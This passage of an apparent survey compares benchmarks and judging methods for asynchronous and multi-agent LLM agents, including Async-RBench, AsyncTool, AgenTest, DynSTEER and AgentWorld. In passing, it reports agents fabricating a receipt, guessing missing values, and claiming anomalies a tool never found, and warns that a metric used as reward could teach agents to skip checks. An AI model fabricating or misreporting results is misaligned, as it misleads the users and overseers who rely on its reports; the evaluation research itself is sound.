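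Responding well to the event and completing the whole task are also fairly separate skills. Qwen3.7 Plus ranked third on DRS but seventh on task success, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked sixth on DRS and third on task success. Making more model calls didn't reliably raise scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 39.7 with 48 calls per run, while Kimi K2.5 scored 26.1 with 125.

In a sample of 106 runs, the most common problem was unreliable verification, such as a test that printed "FAIL" but didn't register as a failure. One agent couldn't find a receipt and made one up. Another accepted two plans that each passed their own checks but together exceeded a shared limit, the same mistake as in run 3.

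Zeng and colleagues tried telling the main agent to rebuild its whole remaining plan whenever a result arrives. They tested this with three agents, and it raised scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points while increasing model calls by 7.5–10.2%. They don't report whether the agents followed the instruction, so the small gains don't show that replanning is useless. In run 4, though, a new plan helps only if O correctly works out that the lost room affects the draft and not the flight.

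### Does asynchronous delivery cause more failures?

The nine agents also did the same tasks with batched delivery, in which the controller waits for all the required subagents and then presents their results together. Mean task success was 29.7% with batched delivery and 26.0% with asynchronous delivery. Every agent's success rate was lower with asynchronous delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points, and eight of the nine used more tokens.

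The gap is probably not just noise. If the two modes were equally hard, each agent would have about an even chance of doing worse in either, and nine out of nine would be a 1-in-512 coincidence. But the comparison doesn't show that asynchrony itself was the cause, for three reasons:

- The subagents ran separately in each mode, so the main agent may have received better or worse results.
- The controller chose awkward arrival times on purpose. Natural ones might do less harm.
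- The main agent had the same limit of 100 responses in both modes, but asynchronous delivery gave it more occasions to use them up.

Individual runs have the same ambiguity. In one database task, two agents succeeded with batched delivery. With asynchronous delivery, they opened the database before any report had arrived and without first decoding its encrypted log, then guessed the missing values. Acting too early caused the failure, but waiting for the reports wouldn't have been enough, because no subagent's report contained the full answer in either mode.

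A cleaner experiment would save the subagents' results once, then deliver the same results all together, one by one, or in the order they originally finished. It should also measure completion time, because asynchronous work is meant to save time, and a large gain in speed might be worth a slightly lower success rate.

### AsyncTool: using the waiting time

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tests the simpler skill of doing something useful while a tool is running. The benchmark gives one agent two or three unrelated subtasks at once, such as buying shares and creating a folder. After each call, the agent learns only that the tool is still running, and the result comes later. A good agent requests the company's ticker symbol, works on the folder while it waits, and then uses the symbol to check the share price.

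There are 712 combinations, built from 358 single tasks. Each subtask has its own reference trajectory, so the order in which the agent switches between subtasks doesn't matter. The benchmark scores a run at three levels:

- The step scores are F1 scores for choosing the right functions and the right parameters.
- A subtask passes if the run's results include all the results of the reference calls and the environment ends in the right state.
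- The whole task passes if every subtask passes both checks.

GPT-4.1 did best of 19 models. It scored 96.2 for functions and 84.1 for parameters, passed 67.1% of subtasks and completed 38.1% of whole tasks. If every subtask had an independent 67.1% chance of passing, the model would complete about 36% of the tasks, so the drop from subtasks to whole tasks is not a sign of a special difficulty with coordination.

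Delays seem to make the subtasks themselves harder. Llama 3.3 70B completed 20.6% of subtask pairs when results came back immediately and about 9% when they came late. Two smaller models also did much worse with the delay. These comparisons are better evidence that delay causes the drop than the one in Async-RBench, because they involve no subagents whose work can vary between the two settings. But the models are old, and current ones may handle delays better.

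The typical mistake is to continue without information the agent is still waiting for. In one example, the agent asked for Alpha Tech's ticker symbol and, before the answer came, looked up the price of "ATGL". The right symbol was "ALPH". Other agents forgot a subtask or used one subtask's tools for another.

Shi and colleagues also measure the most consecutive turns that an agent spends on one subtask. A lower number suggests better use of the waiting time, but some small models switched often and still failed. The measure is therefore informative only alongside the success rate.

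As described, AsyncTool's trajectory check only confirms that the reference results appear among the run's results, so an agent that guessed the right ticker symbol would pass. The subtasks are also unrelated, so a late result never makes finished work wrong. AsyncTool can test whether F and H wait for their searches before booking, but it can't test the response to the lost room in run 4.

### Reproducible or natural arrival times

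A fixed schedule makes results repeatable, but the choice of schedule can decide which model looks best. Shi and colleagues repeated their test with several delays, measured in turns. These are the percentages of whole tasks that four of the models completed:

| Model | Main test | Random, 0–1 turns | Random, 1–2 turns | Fixed, 2 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.1 | 34.6 | 29.5 | 26.4 |
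| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.4 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 35.5 | 28.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen-Max | 25.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |

Qwen-Max ranked last of the four models in the main test but first with a fixed delay of two turns. With random delays of zero or one turn, all four scored within about a point of each other. A ranking from a single delay schedule is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to handle delays.

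Async-RBench avoids part of this problem by tying delivery to the agent's progress instead of a number of turns, so a slow agent and a fast one can both get the bad news after writing the draft. But in the research-proposal example, the maximum waiting time ran out, and the controller released the target result before at least one of the results that should have preceded it. A contract that assumes earlier work may then not fit the situation. Zeng and colleagues log these cases but don't report how common they are. Scoring them separately would show whether they matter.

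Controlled delivery also can't show how often a situation arises in ordinary use. A developer needs natural runs for that, like those Li and colleagues examined. The developer can find common timing failures in natural runs, then reproduce each one with controlled delivery to compare agents or check a fix. In the trip example, the developer would deliver the news of the lost room at each of the four moments in the first table, with a contract for each.

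### Overlapping events and early endings

Async-RBench has only one target event per task, and the controller spaces out the other results. In practice, two reports can arrive together or affect the same work. Suppose the airline moves the flight to the next day while O is replacing the lost room. If O has already booked a room for the original date, it has to change that booking; otherwise it only has to search for a different date. The DRS formula can average over several events, but the contract for the second event depends on how O handled the first. Someone would have to write a contract for each combination or define the requirements in terms of the current bookings.

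A run scores zero if it ends before the target event arrives, a rule that is harder to justify in some scenarios than in others. Zero is fair if the main agent delegated necessary work and finished without it. For example, in one of the benchmark's scheduling tasks, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while another subagent still had a required set of plans, and the shutdown cancelled that subagent.

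But if the event duplicates a report the agent has already handled, finishing before it arrives does no harm. The rule may therefore account for some of the very low average of 8.6 on duplicates. Run 4 has a similar problem. If O has both confirmations, sends the itinerary and finishes a minute before the hotel loses the room, it scores 0, while an O that reads about the loss and ignores it scores 18.8. Reporting the share of runs that ended early and the average score of the rest separately would be more informative.

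## Judging a run without a reference trajectory

Someone has to write Event Response Contracts, graphs, milestones and most rules before the run. An evaluator can avoid this work by checking only the result, or by judging the path without a description of what it should have been.

### The case for checking only the result

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) points out that two agents with the same starting point may search three sources or ten, or use different tools, and still find the same answer. This is a good reason not to prescribe a single path, but a weaker reason to ignore the path, because a dependency graph already accepts all six valid orders of the trip, and a rule about "confirmed transport" accepts a train as well as a flight.

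Reference trajectories take a lot of work to write and are never complete. Anthropic's later guide to agent evaluations reports that agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers didn't anticipate, and says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". But checks of results can also be too narrow. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the benchmark was fixed and the agent was given a less restrictive setup, the score was 95%.

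The last premise is that users care about results. A customer with a flight, a room and a correct itinerary doesn't mind which agent searched first. But a good result may be luck. In run 2, the early itinerary harms the customer only if the seat disappears before F books it. If this happens in 5% of runs, ten test runs have a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of all looking fine, and a developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If seats never sell out in the test environment, checking the result will never find the mistake. Checking the order of the agents' actions finds it in the first run.

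This is how two checks of the final state judge the trip:

| What happened | Right verdict | Bookings and itinerary | Bookings, itinerary and total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| Run 2, itinerary sent too early | fail | pass | pass |
| Run 3, 100 euros over budget | fail | pass | fail |
| Run 4, room replaced and draft corrected | pass | pass | pass |
| Run 4, outdated itinerary sent | fail | fail | fail |

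With the total cost included, the check works well for a test that takes a few lines of code. It gives the wrong result only for run 2, and it accepts the repair in run 4, which a fixed sequence or an ordinary dependency graph would reject.

Anthropic still recommends some evaluation of the path. In its 2025 post, it says an evaluation should judge whether agents got the right result "while also following a reasonable process". For complex workflows, it suggests checkpoints by which particular changes should have occurred. A checkpoint that requires both bookings before the itinerary would catch run 2, but it is also a small reference trajectory. In the later guide's example, a support agent must make a call that verifies the customer's identity and issue a refund of no more than 100. Anthropic also tells developers there to read transcripts regularly.

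The 2025 system was also an easy case for judging by results. Its subagents mostly searched for information, so there was little shared state to cause conflicts, and the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish. Even so, human testers noticed a flaw in the process that the automated evaluations had missed. The early agents consistently chose content farms over more authoritative sources that ranked lower in search results.

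Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks and recommends "outcome-based checks". Its example is an LLM judge that decides whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely, so the judge still has to look at the steps.

### Failures that the final state doesn't show

Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTest*, measured how many failures a check of the final state would miss. In their opening example, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. Nothing in the database looks wrong, because Bob could have made the same request himself.

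Their method generates its own rules:

1. A language model extracts business rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and adds others from general knowledge of the industry.
2. It splits each rule into specific cases. Each case states a situation, a request and the behaviour that the rule then requires, permits or forbids.
3. A program changes the database so that the situation holds, and a simulated user makes the request.
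4. Ordinary code checks the tool calls, their order and the data. An LLM judge checks the conversation and has to support its verdict with quotations from the trace.

Quan and colleagues ran 1,512 of these tests on each of two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, which acted as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Two people reviewed every run and confirmed violations of 89 rules by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 by Qwen-3.8-Flash, counting each specific case as a rule.

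In 60% of the faulty runs on DeepSeek and 59% on Qwen, checking the final state alone couldn't reveal the violation. These runs include the 42% and 37% of faulty runs, respectively, in which the agent left the database unchanged. In the rest of them, the agent produced a state that a run without any violation could also have produced, as with Bob's bag. Detecting the violation in the other 40% or so of faulty runs requires comparing the final state with every state a correct run could reach, so a practical check would probably catch fewer.

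These shares count only the faulty runs. On DeepSeek, 7.7% of runs had a violation, so violations that the final state couldn't reveal occurred in less than 5% of all runs. The simulated users were also designed to be difficult. For example, some narrowly failed a condition for a refund or cancellation, and others supplied a value that the agent should have looked up. With cooperative users, the same agents broke only six of the 504 rules tested.

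Cao and colleagues found a much higher rate of violations on the older τ-bench, but they counted any violation in a run, while Quan and colleagues counted only confirmed violations of the one rule under test. The two studies therefore provide little evidence of how common hidden violations are in ordinary use. Both found that checking the result misses many violations.

Some of the violations are debatable. On DeepSeek, 45 of the 89 broken rules appear nowhere in the agent's instructions or tool descriptions. Quan and colleagues count these as defects of the whole system, which seems right for Bob's credit card but may be harsh when the rule is less obvious. The generated rules also need review. Human annotators judged 88% of the 551 rules correct, and only 80.6% of those that came from general knowledge.

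All the agents in the study worked alone. AgenTest may be less suited to teams because it tests one rule at a time. Simpler test methods found 20 violations on DeepSeek and 25 on Qwen that AgenTest missed, mostly in long tasks that combined several goals. Run 3 is similar because F and H overspend only when their two reasonable tasks are combined.

### Having a language model read the whole trace

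An LLM judge can read the complete trace and recognize a good strategy that nobody listed in advance. But it can also be slow, as in ForestBench's comparison, and unreliable, as in Gaia2's tests.

Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, tested a judge on 225 traces from a multi-agent system for industrial maintenance. Its agents retrieve sensor data, look up ways that equipment can fail, forecast measurements and create work orders. Another agent writes the final answer. In one run, the tool for detecting anomalies in a chiller's water flow returned nothing, but the agent writing the answer told the user that it had found anomalies. The answer looks normal, so a judge has to read the trace to see that nothing supports it.

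The judge looked for five kinds of mistake, all of which Badave and colleagues call hallucinations. Human reviewers labelled the same traces without relying on the judge's verdicts, spending 8 to 12 minutes per trace. Their labels are the ground truth in the table.

| Kind of mistake | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural: an agent skips, reorders or invents a step | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Factual: a claim contradicts the data | 0.68 | 0.77 |
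| Scope: an agent acts outside its role | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Logical: a conclusion doesn't follow | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Referential: an agent refers to something that never happened | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The judge and the reviewers agreed on whether a run contained any mistake in 78.6% of cases. That is only 10.3 percentage points better than a judge that flagged every run would have done, because the reviewers found mistakes in 68.3% of the runs. The published precision and recall imply that the judge caught 141 of the 153 faulty runs but also flagged 36 of the 71 clean ones. This judge was too strict, whereas Gaia2's was too lenient, so a developer can't assume that a judge errs in a particular direction.

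The very low recall for referential mistakes may be due to the judge's prompt, which has fields for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but no separate field for tool results. A judge can't easily tell that an agent invented an earlier result if it doesn't see the real ones. Having the expected answer also makes the task easier than judging with no reference at all.

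The study also shows that acting in the correct order doesn't guarantee a run without mistakes. Mistakes occurred in 43.7% of runs where the agents acted in the correct order and 86.6% of runs where they didn't. A flag for clear and well-justified reasoning predicted mistakes much better, with mistakes in 9.1% of runs with the flag and 94.3% of those without it. But the judgments about reasoning and mistakes may overlap, since anyone who notices an unsupported claim will probably also consider the reasoning poorly justified.

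Every trace in the study is a single sequence, so the results don't show how well a judge handles interleaved agents. Run 3 would probably be difficult because the judge would have to notice that two acceptable bookings together exceed a budget mentioned elsewhere, and this judge was weak at finding mistakes that require connecting several steps. A judge that reads only the merged log may also blame O for ignoring information that hadn't reached it yet. Showing the judge which messages each agent had received before each action could help prevent this.

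Anthropic's advice on prompting judges has changed. In its 2025 post, Anthropic reported that a single call covering every criterion was the most consistent and agreed most closely with human judgments. Its later guide recommends a separate judge for each criterion, with the option to answer "Unknown". Which works better may depend on the task, so both are worth trying on some human-labelled runs.

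### Judging one stage at a time

*DynSTEER* divides the trace into stages so that the judge doesn't have to assess it all at once. Before the run, a language model writes several plans from the task description and the list of tools. The software discards invalid plans, such as those that name a tool that doesn't exist, and keeps the milestones that appear in more than half of the remaining plans. It decides the order of the milestones in a similar way. The method therefore uses a reference, but a person doesn't have to write it.

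Each time the agent reaches a milestone, the software evaluates the stage that led to it on up to seven dimensions, such as progress, safety and efficiency. There are three levels of judge:

- Ordinary code checks error codes, formats and fixed rules.
- An LLM scores all the relevant dimensions together.
- A more expensive LLM judge examines one dimension in depth, in several passes.

A dimension with a low or uncertain score gets a stronger judge in the next stage and also more weight. If $w_d$ is the weight of dimension $d$, $s_d$ its score and $u_d$ the judge's uncertainty, the next weight is

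$$w_d' = \frac{w_d\, e^{\alpha(1-s_d)+\beta u_d}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\alpha(1-s_k)+\beta u_k}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. For example, suppose there are two dimensions with equal weights, the agent scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, $\alpha$ is 1 and the judge is certain. The stage scores 0.5. The weights then become 0.27 and 0.73, so exactly the same performance in the next stage scores 0.27.

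This helps direct expensive judging at an agent's weak points, but using the same weights for the score means that identical work can get a lower score just because it comes later. With concurrent agents, the order in which stages finish depends on timing, so two equivalent runs can get different scores. A simple fix would be to keep the adaptive judging but use fixed weights for the score.

*DynSTEER* compares this method with judging whole traces on two benchmarks, using four models as agents. A measure of how well the scores separate the models rose from 0.027 to 0.050 on ToolSandbox and from 0.032 to 0.086 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The method also stops a run when the agent attempts a dangerous action, keeps scoring badly or makes no progress. Stopping early avoided 17.7% of the steps on ToolSandbox and 8.4% on SWE-bench Pro.

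A judge can spread the models' scores further apart by exaggerating small differences, so better separation doesn't guarantee better accuracy. On SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked last of the four models with whole-trace judging and second with DynSTEER. At least one of these rankings must be wrong, and the spread of the scores doesn't show which. Likewise, stopping runs early avoids wasted work only if those runs would have failed. Letting them continue in a test would show how many recover.

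Stages are also less helpful when agents work in parallel. A stage starts at the last milestone that every route to the current milestone must pass through. For O's itinerary in the trip, that is the delegation, because one route goes through F and the other through H. The final stage therefore contains everything both subagents did. The judge may then notice the overspending in run 3, but with 20 subagents it would be reading almost the whole trace again.

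### Tracing contributions back from success

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a team's work was useful. Its benchmark has 100 human-written tasks and 100 variants, set in an online role-playing game. Between 3 and 20 agents with different skills have to cooperate, for example by mining ore, smelting it and forging a sword. They coordinate by chat and can't see each other's observations or reasoning.

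If the task succeeds, the evaluator first identifies the actions that directly achieved the goal. It then goes back through the run one round at a time, asking an LLM which actions made any of the already identified ones possible. If $C$ is the resulting set of contributing actions and $T$ is the set of all actions by all agents, then

$$\text{Causal Collaboration Effectiveness} = \frac{|C|}{|T|}.$$

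A failed task scores 0. In the paper's example, 12 of 27 actions contributed to crafting an item for a wizard, so the score is 0.44.

The approach allows any order of actions and any strategy, and each question to the LLM is fairly narrow, such as whether catching shrimp enabled an agent to hand them over later. Shu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that these answers are more reproducible than a rating of teamwork from 1 to 5. An evaluator with vector clocks could make the process even more reliable by asking only about pairs of actions in which the first could have influenced the second.

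These are the results for the 100 human-written tasks. The last column divides the published score by the success rate.

| Model | Tasks completed | Published score | Score per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.63 |

Shu and colleagues score every failed task as zero, which largely explains their conclusion that less than a third of all actions contributed to completing the tasks, even for the best model. If the published score is the average over all tasks, about 57% to 65% of the actions in a typical successful run contributed. The models differed much more in how often they succeeded than in how much work they wasted in successful runs. Reporting the success rate and the average score for successful runs separately would be clearer.

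In the trip example, all six actions of run 1 contribute to the result, so it scores 1. One useless extra hotel search lowers this to 6/7, or 0.86. If H replaces the lost room in run 4 with a new search and booking, the score is 6/8, because the original search and booking no longer contribute. Run 2 scores 1 if the customer ends up with a valid itinerary, even though O sent it too early.

A more serious problem is that a careful check may also count as waste if it finds no problem. Suppose H reads the hotel's cancellation terms before booking and finds them acceptable. H would have made the same booking without reading them, so the run scores 6/7, the same as the run with the useless search. If the terms had been bad and H had chosen another hotel, reading them would have counted as useful. The score therefore depends on what the check finds, even though checking is equally sensible in both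 cases.

An LLM may more generously judge that the check enabled the booking, but then the score depends on how it interprets "enabled". Using the metric as a training reward could teach agents to skip checks that usually find nothing, including the refund agent's eligibility check. A developer can reduce this risk by listing the required checks and leaving them out of both counts.

*AgentWorld* also doesn't test concurrency. Although the underlying game runs in real time, the benchmark makes the agents act in a fixed order, each waiting for the previous action to finish.

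### Which agent went wrong?

A contribution score is zero for every failed run, and those are the runs developers most need to understand. Failure attribution starts from the failure and tries to identify the responsible agent and step. Work on this goes back to MAST, a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues. According to Badave and colleagues, it has 14 types of failure and was validated on more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Attribution has to identify who made a mistake and when, in addition to the type of mistake that a taxonomy describes.

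Yu and colleagues' 77% accuracy in 2026 depended on having a reference run and exactly one faulty agent. They also only had to name the agent, which is easier than finding the faulty step.

Natural failures are harder to attribute. Nearly half of the faulty runs in the industrial study contained more than one kind of mistake. Procedural mistakes were most often in the agents' actions, referential mistakes in their reasoning, and factual mistakes in their final responses, so a log that keeps only tool calls will lack the evidence for many of these mistakes.

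Human labels can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that an error often starts before the step that annotators marked as decisive, so a method that correctly identified where it started would lose points.

#### Two first errors

In a single sequence, the first error is the earliest one. But suppose F books a flight on the wrong day and H books a room in the wrong city, and neither has heard from the other. F's mistake comes first in some interleavings and H's in others, so the order in the log doesn't identify a meaningful first error.

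The happened-before relation gives a better definition. If $X$ is the set of mistakes in a run, the first errors are

$$\{\, e \in X : \text{there is no } e' \in X \text{ with } e' \to e \,\}.$$

A mistake is a first error if no other mistake could have influenced it. Both wrong bookings qualify, so the evaluator should report both. If O had told H the wrong city, O's instruction would be a first error and H's booking would not.

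Under another definition, a step is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but a concurrent run can have several decisive steps or none. When one booking is for the wrong day and the other is for the wrong city, correcting either one leaves the other wrong, so neither is decisive. In run 3, either a cheaper flight or a cheaper room would have kept the trip within budget, so both bookings are decisive, even though each was reasonable given the balance its agent had read. O's delegation may also be decisive, because O could have given each subagent its own share of the money.

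Checking whether a step is decisive also requires many reruns. When Luan and colleagues reran runs without changing anything, the reruns often failed, so one failed rerun after correcting a step is weak evidence that the step wasn't decisive.

A benchmark that accepts only one agent and one step per run as the correct answer will mark some correct answers wrong. It could instead label every first error and score answers by precision and recall. A method that names only F's wrong date, one of the two first errors, would then have perfect precision and a recall of one half.

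The cause of a mistake may matter more than its position when repairing the system. Quan and colleagues distinguish rules that nobody stated, stated rules that the agent ignored, and rules that it tried to follow but misapplied. They recommend stating the missing rules or enforcing them in the tools, enforcing ignored rules in the tools, and wording misapplied rules more clearly. If nobody told F and H that they shared a budget, the overspending in run 3 broke an unstated rule. A booking tool that rejected any payment above the remaining balance would have prevented it, whichever agent the evaluator blamed.
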